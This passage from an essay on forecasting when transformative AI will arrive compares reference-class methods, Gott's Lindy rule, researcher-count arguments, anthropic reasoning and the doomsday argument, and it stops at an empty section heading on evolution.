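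AI could also be compared with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which are used throughout the economy. The comparison is more useful for estimating the size of AI's effect than its date. Robin Hanson, one of Davidson's reviewers, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world economic growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no single technology visibly changed it. If AI is like the computer, it could be very useful without ever being transformative in the sense used here.

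Davidson finds open mathematical conjectures the least informative class, but their resolution rate of about 1 in 170 per year still implies a chance of nearly 6% over ten years and an even chance after almost 120 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own class consists of the great accelerations in economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, takes 54 estimates of total world output, going back two million years, and fits them with a few *growth modes*, each with a constant doubling time. This is the version he prefers:

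| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world output due to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 so far |

World output now doubles about every 15 years. In this model, the shift from farming to industry is slow and still unfinished, and the economy is approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson also fits a simpler model, the sum of four exponential curves, in which industry doubles output every 15 years. That model has an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he finds hard to interpret.

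He estimates when the next mode will begin by assuming that industry will last for as many doublings as some earlier mode did. In the simpler model, the next mode begins in 2032 if industry matches farming and in 2066 if it matches hunting. Matching the unexplained 58-year mode gives 1963. Matching the growth of animal brains before humans, which doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years, gives 2162. His preferred model gives 1976, 1996 and, using brains, 2072. Counting the doublings in another way gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. The ten dates range from 1963 to 2162, and three of them had passed before he wrote the paper.

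Hanson estimates the speed of the next mode in the same way. In the preferred model, the doubling time halved more than seven times from each mode to the next, so each mode grew well over a hundred times faster than the one before. After another such jump from 6.3 years, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson uses rounder speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and expects a doubling time of a week to a month. Dividing the present doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range of a week to a month fits a starting doubling time of about six years, which the economy has not reached.

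Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the real figure of 37. The one he prefers predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. It did get the new doubling time almost exactly right. He concludes that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates, which is a weakness when the aim is to forecast a date.

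His own summaries also vary in strength. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his June 1998 announcement of the work, Hanson (1998) suggested a new mode within about fifty years, with a doubling time of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he says only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

The data are also poor. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built an elaborate growth model himself, doubts that "fancy math" on such data teaches us more than informal debate. He also warns that if we count any gap between a curve and the data as error, every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Hanson did compare his modes with one rival, a single smoothly accelerating curve, which fitted much worse and implied infinite output in 2004. That is a good reason to reject that curve, but it doesn't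 show that history really comes in modes.

The four classes lead to very different expectations:

| Reference class | What happened in it | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of imminent AI | Many failed or came true late | Distrust early dates |
| General-purpose technologies | No visible change in the growth rate | Useful but gradual effects, no date |
| Open mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 resolved per year | Nearly 6% in ten years |
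| Economic growth modes | Two or three huge accelerations | Dramatic change, probably within a century |

### The dispute over outside views

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, have argued over such comparisons for years. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) holds that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution, like balls from one bag. He regards anything less as an analogy, and says people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concludes that there "*is* no outside view of when AI will arrive", and that anyone who names a date is in trouble. His objection applies equally to the base rates used by sceptics and enthusiasts.

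Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons don't need such a strict condition. He even proposed a reference class for events that supposedly have none, made up of past predictions of events that the predictor said were unprecedented. The idea is clever because claims of uniqueness are common and we can check how they turned out. But the class is very mixed, and its base rate would depend heavily on who compiled it.

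Three years later, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson said he preferred outside views mainly because people reasoning about details forget how quickly errors build up. A scenario with five steps, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of happening as described, yet it may feel close to certain. He then presented the growth modes as an outside view of the next great change.

Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes how people tend to answer one reference class with another, which he calls "reference class tennis". A blogger called taw had put belief in an intelligence explosion in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson put the explosion in the class of growth accelerations and expected another one. Counting more cases won't settle such a dispute, because each side can keep proposing new classes.

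In *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson writes that his reference class was neither the only outside view nor necessarily the best, and that inside and outside views usually have roughly comparable value. He evidently also wrote a comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, accepting that the two form a continuum and arguing that everybody reasons with abstractions and what matters is how well grounded they are. That brings him closer to Yudkowsky than their earlier exchange suggests, since Yudkowsky's objection to the analogies was roughly that they were not well grounded.

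Kokotajlo objects to the phrase "outside view" because people use it for many different methods. His list of things that people around him called an outside view includes reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, corrections for suspected bias, and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. Cotra's Biological Anchors model appeared on both this list and his list of things called an inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The research on planning supports reference classes, but the other methods get credit for it because they share the name. He therefore recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

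One critic replied that people usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough. This smaller change would at least stop people from assuming that there is only one outside view. Kokotajlo's proposal has the advantage that a forecaster who says "reference class" must say which class, and why.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky suggested that a forecaster is only making an analogy if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. This test works well for tunnels but less well for growth modes, because hunting, farming and industry are so unlike one another that AI might easily pass. A forecaster could make the test even easier to pass by adding members that are less alike.

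### Can a rule choose the class?

The simplest remedy is to average the classes. The commuter could average 10%, 15% and 40% to get about 22%, so that she doesn't rely entirely on a bad class. But she could also have included trains with blue carriages, trains on even-numbered dates and trains with a driver called Tom, each late 10% of the time, which would bring the average down to about 16%. She will want to leave those three out because she knows that things like paint don't delay trains, but averaging doesn't show her which classes to exclude.

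Davidson's reweighting improves on a plain average, but we can't use the absence of AGI so far to choose among the slower reference classes, because decades of failure were likely under all of them.

Another rule, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases for reliable statistics. The commuter would reject snowy Mondays, which include only three trains, and use a wider class. But the rule doesn't determine whether that class should be all snowy days or all Mondays, or whether twenty snowy trains are enough, when 8 late out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 20% to 60%. For AI, the narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, which has only one case, still unfinished. Any class with several completed cases is wide enough that people can dispute whether it is the right comparison.

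Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that modern statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when there are many predictions to make, although they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, a railway that predicts thousands of delays can check its forecasts for Mondays and for snow, and correct both. But AGI will arrive for the first time at most once, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against.

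That leaves choosing the class by causal similarity, which the commuter would probably do anyway. She uses the snowy trains because she knows that snow delays trains by freezing the points, the moving rails that switch a train between tracks. If she learns that the railway fitted heaters to the points last summer, she should stop trusting the 40%, even though the records haven't changed.

Choosing between Hanson's class and the computer's also requires a claim about causes, which the forecaster has to make before she can count past events. Hanson argues that human time and attention are the scarcest things in the economy, and that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. A machine that could replace workers would remove that limit if factories could copy it far faster than people can raise and educate children. If Hanson is right that AI will do this, it belongs with farming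 and industry. If AI only ever helps workers, the limit will remain and AI belongs with the computer. Using the conjectures requires a causal claim too, because they are the right comparison only if AGI depends on a new insight and not on more chips.

Counting past cases can still supply a number that causal reasoning doesn't. The commuter knows that snow delays trains, but she couldn't calculate from the physics of ice that it delays 40% of them. Similarly, Hanson can't work out from his argument about labour how fast the new economy would grow, so he estimates the speed from the earlier accelerations. He has only two or three of these to count, though, compared with the commuter's twenty trains on snowy days.

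## What follows from how long AI research has gone on, and how many people have done it?

Hanson had two or three past accelerations to count. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs no past cases, only the age of the thing in question. He thought of it in 1969 as a tourist at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Nothing in the Wall's history had determined when he came, so he assumed that he was seeing it at a random point in its life. That gave him a 50% chance of having come during the middle half. If he was at the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over, and it would stand for another 24 years, three times its current age. If he was at the end, three quarters was over, and it would stand for another two years and eight months, a third of its current age. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance that the Wall's remaining life would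 fall between these two figures. It came down twenty years later, and Gott (1993) published the method in *Nature*.

To get the general rule, suppose a process has lasted t years so far and will last T years in all. If we observe it at a random point, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The process lasts at least y more years if T is at least t + y, which is the same as saying that t/T is no more than t/(t+y). So

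chance of lasting at least y more years = t / (t + y)

When y equals t, the chance is one half, so the median remaining life is the present age. Gott usually quotes a 95% range, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it.

### Seventy years without AGI

At the end of 2026, AI research will be 70 years old, counting from the Dartmouth conference. If we treat the search for AGI as a process that ends when someone builds it, Gott's rule gives a median of 70 more years, or 2096. The chance that the search ends by the end of 2036 is 10/80, or 12.5%. The 95% range runs from less than two more years to about 2,700.

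Laplace's rule of succession gave 12% for the same ten years, but this doesn't independently confirm Gott's estimate, because the two formulas are nearly identical. After n years of failure, the chance of failing for another m years is (n+1)/(n+1+m) under Laplace's rule and n/(n+m) under Gott's. Laplace's rule in effect adds one failure to the record, which makes little difference after seventy years of failure. If each trial is a month instead of a year, Laplace's rule gives a 120/961 chance of success within the ten years, which rounds to 12.5%, the same as Gott's.

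Gott's rule would therefore have been far too optimistic in the first years of AI research, which is the same defect that made Davidson reject Laplace's rule. Gott replies in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that he wouldn't use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have been invited to see its beginning. Someone at the start of AI research was not at a random point in its history either. But the starting assumption still affects the forecast seventy years later. Davidson's central estimate, which starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, gives a 2.6% chance by 2036. Gott's rule would give that figure only if AI research were already 369 years old.

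### Alexander's two essays

The rule is better known in AI debates as Lindy's law, and Scott Alexander used it in two essays of May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he imagines someone who knows nothing about geysers walking past one with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. By Gott's formula, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is about one in 900 million. If the last eruption was instead ten minutes ago, the chance is 60/70, or 86%.

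Alexander responds to people who say that AI progress is about to level off. He grants that every such trend ends eventually, and asks when this one will. He dates the present trend, in which larger systems keep getting better, from 2019, although he calls the choice of year somewhat arbitrary. The trend has lasted seven years, so he puts the chance that it ends within another two at 22% (1 − 7/9). If he had counted from 2017, the year he gives for the first GPT model, the chance would have been 18% (1 − 9/11).

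In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he responds to people who think that AGI must be far away because it needs a new invention. He gets a 25% chance of an invention as important as the transformer within three years by setting t/(t+y) equal to 3/4, which makes y a third of t. He dates modern deep learning, the broader method of training large neural networks, to sixteen years ago, so the chance of something that important reaches 25% after five years and four months, which he rounds to five years. A sceptic might add the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he answers that developers spent most of that time scaling up and would not have to do so again.

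In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander states Lindy's law in terms of how long a process lasts "on average". But his 22% chance that the scaling trend ends within two years follows if seven years is the median, which is how he describes it in the geyser example. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law by the average remaining life and derives a distribution from it. If the average equals the present age, the chance of lasting y more years is the square of Gott's figure, and the chance that the scaling trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Gott's rule has no finite average because it gives too much probability to extremely long lives.

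Applied to new paradigms in 2018, when the transformer was a year old, the rule would have given an 8/9 chance of an equally important invention by 2026. On Alexander's account, none has come. One miss at those odds proves little, and 2018 was close to the start of the wait for the next paradigm. But the miss is a reason to distrust the rule in the first years after a breakthrough, though nobody knows how many years that should cover.

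Alexander thinks inventions get harder to find as a field matures, but the growing number of researchers usually makes up for this. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he regards the nine and sixteen years as upper bounds. But if the number of researchers matters that much, counting them directly may be better.

### Counting researchers instead of years

Suppose you are an AI researcher, and assume that you are a random member of everyone who will ever do AI research. There is then a 50% chance that you are in the second half, in which case the final total will be less than twice the number so far. There is a 75% chance that it will be less than four times the number so far. If the running total doubles every d years, it takes d years to double and 2d years to quadruple. The median time left is therefore d, and 75% of the probability falls within 2d. In general,

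chance of lasting at least y more years = 1 / 2^(y/d)

The formula no longer includes the age of the field. If the unit is researchers and their number grows at a steady rate, the chance of success in the coming year stays the same, whereas if the unit is years, each year of failure lowers that chance slightly.

*Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, makes both calculations. It dates the start of AI research to 1950, so counting years gives an even chance of AI by 2080. It then cites figures showing that AI publications more than doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995 and grew by about half every five years after that. From these figures it infers that the total amount of research doubles every five to ten years, and it concludes that there is a 50% chance of AI by 2020 and near certainty by 2035. Even on the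 post's own assumptions, 2035 is too early. A 95% chance requires 4.3 doublings, which would take until 2037 at five years each and until 2058 at ten.

The kind of AI the post meant did not arrive by 2020, but that doesn't refute the method. The formula gives a 22% chance that such AI would not arrive between 2015 and the end of 2026 if the doubling time is five years, and a 47% chance if it is ten.

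Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophes, uses the argument as one of five lines of evidence in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021). He estimates the earliest date worth preparing for, which he defines as the point where the probability reaches about 10%, rather than the median date. He reasons that the number of people in a position to ask the question doubles every five to ten years, so we probably live about a decade before AI research ends, which puts the end around 2030.

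Turchin also gives a quicker version, which he calls "just a speculation". Counting years from 1951 to 2018 gave him a median of 67 more years, or 2085. Since the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, he divided 67 by ten and got about seven years, or 2025. The division works if there were ten times as many researchers in 2018 as the average over those 67 years, because the field would then do as much research in 6.7 years as it had done in its entire history. Tenfold growth since some recent date doesn't establish that.

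Changing the unit has a very large effect:

| What we assume we are a random sample of | Median time left after 2026 | Chance of an end by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of AI research since 1956 | 70 years | 12.5% |
| Researchers, if the total doubles every 10 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Researchers, if the total grows by 11% a year | 6.6 years | 65% |
| Researchers, if the total doubles every 5 years | 5 years | 75% |

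Davidson's 11% is the annual growth rate of AI papers, from data published in 2019. The short medians don't depend much on growth continuing. If the total amount of research has been growing by 11% a year and the field then stops expanding, it still takes only about ten years to do as much research as in all the years before. Continued growth matters more for the later dates, because without it, quadrupling the total takes about thirty years instead of thirteen.

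Davidson made the same change of unit when he redefined a trial, but it only raised his forecast for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The change raises the forecast from Gott's rule, also applied at the end of 2020, from 20% to 81%. The effects differ because the two methods assign different chances of success to the same amount of new research. Gott's rule treats you as a random researcher, so the next 1% increase in total research has about a 1% chance of ending the process, however large the total already is. Davidson started with a much lower chance and reduced it further as the failures accumulated. By 2020, his central estimate for the same 1% increase was about 0.05%.

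It isn't obvious which unit is right. One argument for counting researchers is that observers are people, and a randomly chosen person is more likely to live in a decade with many people than in one with few. But most people who want to know when AGI will arrive are not AI researchers. The LessWrong post's author, for example, admits to being an outsider who does no work on AI. Gott's method was supposed to avoid the choice of a reference class, but we still have to choose one when we decide what we are a random sample of.

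### Does your own existence count as evidence?

Philosophers have proposed two principles for reasoning from your place among observers. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in your reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose that either 1 million or 10 million people will ever do AI research, and that you consider the two totals equally likely. You then learn that you are researcher number 500,000. If the running total doubles every seven years, it will reach its final value in seven years if that value is 1 million, or in about thirty if it is 10 million.

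Under SSA, the chance of having exactly your rank is one in a million if the total is 1 million, and one in 10 million if the total is 10 million. Your rank is ten times as likely under the smaller total, so by Bayes' theorem, even prior odds become 10 to 1, which is a 91% probability that the field will end in seven years.

Under SIA, you update on being a researcher at all before you learn your rank. There are ten times as many researchers under the larger total, so this first update makes that total ten times as likely as the smaller one. Learning your rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of ten, which makes the odds even again. Your rank therefore rules out any total below 500,000 but gives you no other information about when the field will end.

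The short timelines in the table therefore require both rapid growth and SSA, or something like it. SIA has an awkward consequence too, since merely finding yourself in the field would make you 91% confident of the larger total before you looked at any evidence about AI. But a forecaster who rejects SIA for that reason still has to defend SSA and explain why her reference class is AI researchers and not, for instance, scientists.

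### The bet on six old dogs

The physicist Carlton Caves reached a similar cancellation without using either principle. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he argues that Gott misstated what it means to arrive at a random time. Someone who visits Berlin at a truly random date will most likely find that the Wall has not gone up yet or has already come down. Suppose that, before the visit, the Wall is equally likely to last 10 years or 100 years in total. The visitor is ten times as likely to find it standing if it lasts 100 years. But if he finds it standing, he is only a tenth as likely to find it eight years old if it lasts 100 years as if it lasts 10. The two factors cancel, so learning that the Wall is eight years old only rules out total lives shorter than eight years.

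Caves accepts Gott's reasoning for someone who finds the Berlin Wall standing and doesn't know when it was built. But that person can't use it to predict when the Wall will fall, because the prediction is a multiple of the Wall's age. Once she learns the age, she should return to her earlier beliefs about how long walls last and rule out any lifespan shorter than that.

In December 1999, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his university department. Six were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at 2 to 1 odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to gain $3,000 in total, with only an 11% risk of losing money overall. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had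 died before doubling their ages.

Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition, and that his rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of them. He had also tested the rule by recording the ages of all 44 plays and musicals open in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The 40 that had closed by 2007 all closed within his 95% range. For the 313 heads of state and government in office that day, the range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided.

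These tests are less impressive than they look. The top of a 95% range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so a prediction that wide is hard to get wrong. And in a whole group taken without regard to age, about half the members will be in the second half of their lives, whatever their lifespans. This is true of dogs, but a twelve-year-old dog doesn't have an even chance of reaching twenty-four. Caves accepts the result for groups but objects to Gott also applying it to single cases of known age. AI research is such a case, since we know roughly when it began.

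AI research differs from an old dog in that we know the dog is old because we have seen many dogs die, whereas nobody has seen a field reach AGI. Caves allows for such cases. He shows that Gott's rule follows if, before learning the age, the forecaster gives each possible total life T a weight proportional to 1/T². With these weights, something has an even chance of reaching twice its current age, whether that age is ten years or a thousand, so no length of time is special. Caves calls Gott's rule the best bet when a forecaster can't identify any time scale that matters.

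Gott gets the same forecasts from a different starting distribution. He agrees that the cancellation holds for a forecaster with data on how long such things last, but denies that it holds for one with only a vague prior. He also agrees that more information gives better forecasts. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the rule gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Data on earlier presidents narrowed the range to between 72 and 4,295 days. Election rules and term limits, combined with data on deaths and resignations, narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton left office 2,795 days later.

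So the dispute over AI depends on whether we know of any time scale for building AGI. Davidson thought we knew a little. The ambitious technologies on his list took a median of 75 years, and if AGI is typical of them, his formula gives a 6.5% chance of AGI by 2036, about half the figure from Gott's rule. His method is close to what Caves recommends, since he chooses a distribution on other grounds and then rules out the years that have already passed.

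A baseball forecast is more like forecasting AGI than the example of the dogs is, because it concerns a success that hadn't happened yet. In 1996, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave them only a 10% chance of winning by then, and that giving every team in the league the same chance each year would have made it 26%. We can't tell from one win which forecast was better, but the equal-chance forecast took into account how many rivals the White Sox had. Their long drought mostly reflected bad luck and bad teams, and it didn't change that number.

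### Success is not the only way to end

The rule predicts when a process will end but not how. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that its argument instead supports the conclusion that the exponential growth of human AI research will probably stop by 2035. Growth might stop because someone has built a very capable AI, but also because researchers have found that they can't build one, moved on to more interesting problems or run out of money. Another commenter adds that humanity might go extinct first. A government ban could also end the growth.

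If a forecaster thinks a search that ends by 2036 has a 60% chance of ending in AGI, the 12.5% becomes 7.5%, and the 65% in the table becomes 39%. She can't get the 60% from the rule. To estimate it, she has to know something about governments, budgets and the difficulty of the problem, which the method was meant to let her ignore. Turchin accepts the point, and writes that his argument implies either the creation of AI in the 2020s or some other global catastrophe soon.

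### Who asks when AGI will arrive?

Gott could say that the timing of his visit to Berlin had nothing to do with how close the Wall was to falling. A person who asks about AGI in 2026 can't easily say the same about the timing of their question, because many people took it up when AI systems became impressive. If such progress comes shortly before AGI, these people are probably asking near the end of the wait, and 70 more years is too long an estimate. If it comes with every wave of enthusiasm, including the ones that fade, the timing of their question tells us very little about how close AGI is. We would have to look at the systems themselves to decide between these possibilities.

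Turchin makes the bias part of his argument. He writes that the idea of reasoning from one's position as an observer dates from 1973 and became popular only in the 1990s, so the people who might apply it to AI are concentrated near the end of the period. He concludes that he is probably near the end too. But the audience for an idea can grow for reasons unconnected with AI, such as the internet and LessWrong, both of which Turchin mentions.

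*The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies the method to the people who use it. It counts mentions on LessWrong of the doomsday argument, which uses the same reasoning to predict how many humans will ever live. Members had mentioned the argument 44 times in the sixteen years from the site's start in 2009 to 2025. The median forecast is therefore another 44 mentions over another sixteen years, which puts the last mention in about 2041. The parody concludes that AI timelines are long and that we can relax. It also cites a similar but serious calculation from 2018, in which Turchin gave believers in the doomsday argument a 50% chance of disappearing by 2043.

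The two predictions agree because one series was sixteen years old in 2025 and the other was 25 years old in 2018, and the rule predicts an end in the early 2040s for anything of about those ages in those years. The same caution applies when forecasters cite agreement with other methods as support for these arguments. Turchin found such agreement for two dates sixty years apart. He remarks that 2085, which he got from counting years, is surprisingly close to a survey median of 2062, and that 2025, which he got from counting researchers, fits his estimate from computer hardware.

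## Do our place in history and our own evolution say anything about when AI arrives?

Gott's rule assumes that there is nothing special about the moment when we ask our question. But many people who expect transformative AI this century think it will settle the future of civilisation for millions or billions of years, which would make the people alive when it arrives more important than almost anyone before or after them. Some philosophers find this too great a coincidence to believe, and others take it as a sign that humanity will end soon. A separate argument is that AI can't be very hard to build, given that we evolved at all.

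### A suspicious coincidence

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) asks in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He measures a person's influence by how much good she could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history, but had no way to know it, was not influential in this sense.

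MacAskill gets his starting probability from SSA, under which your chance of being among the m most influential of n people is m/n. Suppose a hundred trillion people are still to come, which is few if humanity ever settles other stars. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a hundred million. To raise it to about one in ten, you would need evidence that is ten million times as likely if you are that influential as if you aren't. On certain assumptions, a randomised trial result that just reaches statistical significance is only about three times as likely if the trial's hypothesis is true as if it is false. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction could be millions of times stronger than that.

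We sometimes believe things that started with a tiny probability. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we trust our eyes when we see one. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks our apparent importance is like the perfect order, because bad reasoning is a good rival explanation for it. People notice the events around them more easily than those of distant centuries. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si told his ruler that the chance to defeat the feudal lords was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), MacAskill put the probability that we live at the most influential time between 0.1% and 1%, and called the range very unstable.

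MacAskill concludes that anyone who doubts that we are extremely influential must also reject a well-known story about AI, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that story, a superintelligent system arrives in the coming decades or centuries and its goals determine everything that follows. For the story to hold, AI has to arrive soon and fix the future permanently, people alive now have to be able to affect how it turns out, and the future has to be vast. Someone could give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, give the other parts a 2% chance of all being true. The whole story would then have a probability of 1%, the top of MacAskill's range. Transformative AI only has to match the industrial revolution in its effects, and there is no need to give another industrial revolution an astronomically small prior. The unlikelihood of our living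 at such an influential time is therefore a reason to doubt some claims about what AI will do, but hardly a reason to expect it later.

### Should the prior favour early times?

Toby Ord, another philosopher, replied in the comments on the 2019 post that MacAskill had chosen the wrong prior. If humanity goes extinct this century, or someone fixes its values for good, no later century can be the decisive one, so Ord prefers a prior that falls over time. He illustrates it with Laplace's rule of succession. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and if none of them contained a decisive event, the chance for the next one is about 1 in 2,000. Ord would rather count people than centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history, and the chance rises to 5%. A variant of the rule that he likes better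 gives 2.5%. Either figure is thousands of times higher than MacAskill's, and ordinary evidence could push it above 10%.

MacAskill answered that nobody would use this rule for other superlatives. The first person born would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person of all time, even if she knew that billions would follow. And if exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4, although one of them must be the strongest. Ord agreed that the rule doesn't suit strength when the total population is known. He reserved it mainly for events that rule out later ones, where the missing quarter is the chance that no such event happens. He also objected that MacAskill's prior leaves almost no chance of extinction or permanent lock-in next century, even after accounting for the evidence.

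History poses a problem for both priors. One commenter pointed out that, under an even prior, a trip to the Moon within humanity's first million years would have been very unlikely. Another replied that a prior like Ord's would have predicted such events much earlier than they happened. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring, partly because it would have predicted that the most influential people lived in the past.

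Ord's model is better for an AI forecast, because a timeline forecast is about when something first happens, not which century ranks highest on some measure. Davidson's semi-informative prior has the same structure. But Ord's 5% is not a probability of transformative AI, since a nuclear war could also be the decisive event. The 5% also depends on when the count begins, a problem Davidson faced too.

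### Is any view of the future ordinary?

Holden Karnofsky was sceptical for years about claims that we live in a special time. His *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* argues that such claims are hard to avoid, even for someone who thinks AI powerful enough to spread civilisation through the galaxy is 500 or 100,000 years away. A galaxy-wide civilisation could last for billions of years, and 100,000 years takes up less than a pixel on Karnofsky's chart of the galaxy's history, so either date would still place us at the very beginning of that civilisation.

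She could also say that humanity will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of the reasons for thinking so above 50%. But he finds it strange to be nearly certain of it, because that requires great confidence about the limits of technology, the choices of future people or the inevitability of extinction.

MacAskill concedes part of this. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for the next 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth can therefore last for only a short stretch of history, and we live in it. He considers this the strongest reason to think our time is unusually influential.

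Karnofsky's reply weakens the objection from coincidence, but it doesn't favour this century over later ones. If we knew that the decisive century would come within the next 100,000 years, and all thousand centuries were equally likely, this one would have only a 0.1% chance. Someone who expects transformative AI in 50 years and someone who expects it in 500 both accept that we live in a strange era, so they need evidence about AI to settle their disagreement. MacAskill has since changed his mind and now thinks we are entering one of the most critical periods ever. A later interview with him by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

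### The doomsday argument

Our position among all humans can also seem to show that humanity will end soon. The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed this *doomsday argument*, which works like the earlier example of the AI researcher who learns her rank. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) supposes that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that you are number 60 billion. Before considering your rank, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Under SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to have that rank if the total is 100 billion. The odds therefore shift from 19 to 1 in favour of the larger total to about 53 to 1 against it, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%.

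Mogensen's own variant uses importance instead of birth rank. Suppose ten billion people live through a period in which humanity could destroy itself, and nobody else in history is as important as they are. They make up 10% of all people if the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. If you are one of them, that again favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand and raises its probability from 5% to 98%. MacAskill also finds it odd that we would be so important, and concludes that we probably aren't. Mogensen accepts that we can keep our hopes for a long future if we become much less confident that we can affect it.

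Both versions support the conclusion that fewer people will live after us than we had thought, but neither shows when the last of them will be born. Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, emphasises that the doomsday argument only shifts the probabilities a person already has, so she would need further assumptions about population and future risks to conclude that humanity will probably end within 200 years. Even the smaller total in Mogensen's example leaves 40 billion people still to be born, which would take about 300 years at roughly 130 million births a year.

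To get a date for AI from the doomsday argument, a forecaster also has to assume that AI is what will end humanity. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 40% chance this century. She also gives humanity a 10% chance of ending with a total of 100 billion people, and otherwise expects 100 trillion. If AI is the only thing that could end humanity early, those 10 points are part of her 40, and the doomsday argument raises her probability of AI this century to 99%. If nuclear war is the only such threat and would come before AI, the same argument lowers it to 0.4%. AI might also create trillions of digital people, and if they count as observers, the doomsday argument is evidence against that kind of AI.

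The usual reply to the doomsday argument is to adopt SIA, which cancels the effect of our rank, as it did for the AI researcher. Bostrom shows that a similar cancellation can happen without SIA. Suppose we knew of a million civilisations that will each have 200 billion members in all, and another million that will each have 200 trillion. Almost all observers belong to the large ones, so before considering our rank we would conclude that humanity is probably one of them. Our early rank would then cancel that conclusion exactly. But this works only if we know the proportion of large civilisations, and we know of no civilisation besides our own.

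With Mogensen's numbers, plain SIA cancels his variant as well, because ten billion people have our importance on either hypothesis. He therefore makes a narrower objection to the doomsday argument. You already know that you occupy a particular place and time, and exactly one observer is there whether humanity's future is short or long. Your birth rank therefore gives you no further evidence about how long that future will be. He argues that his variant doesn't have this flaw.

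SIA also has a serious drawback. Anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of that universe without any astronomical evidence. A forecaster who rejects SIA for this reason must accept SSA and a 98% chance of doom, unless she can find a third principle. Since the choice between SSA and SIA changes the odds by a factor of a thousand and involves no facts about AI, she should leave the doomsday argument out of her forecast of when AI will arrive.

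### Evolution as a proof that AI is feasible

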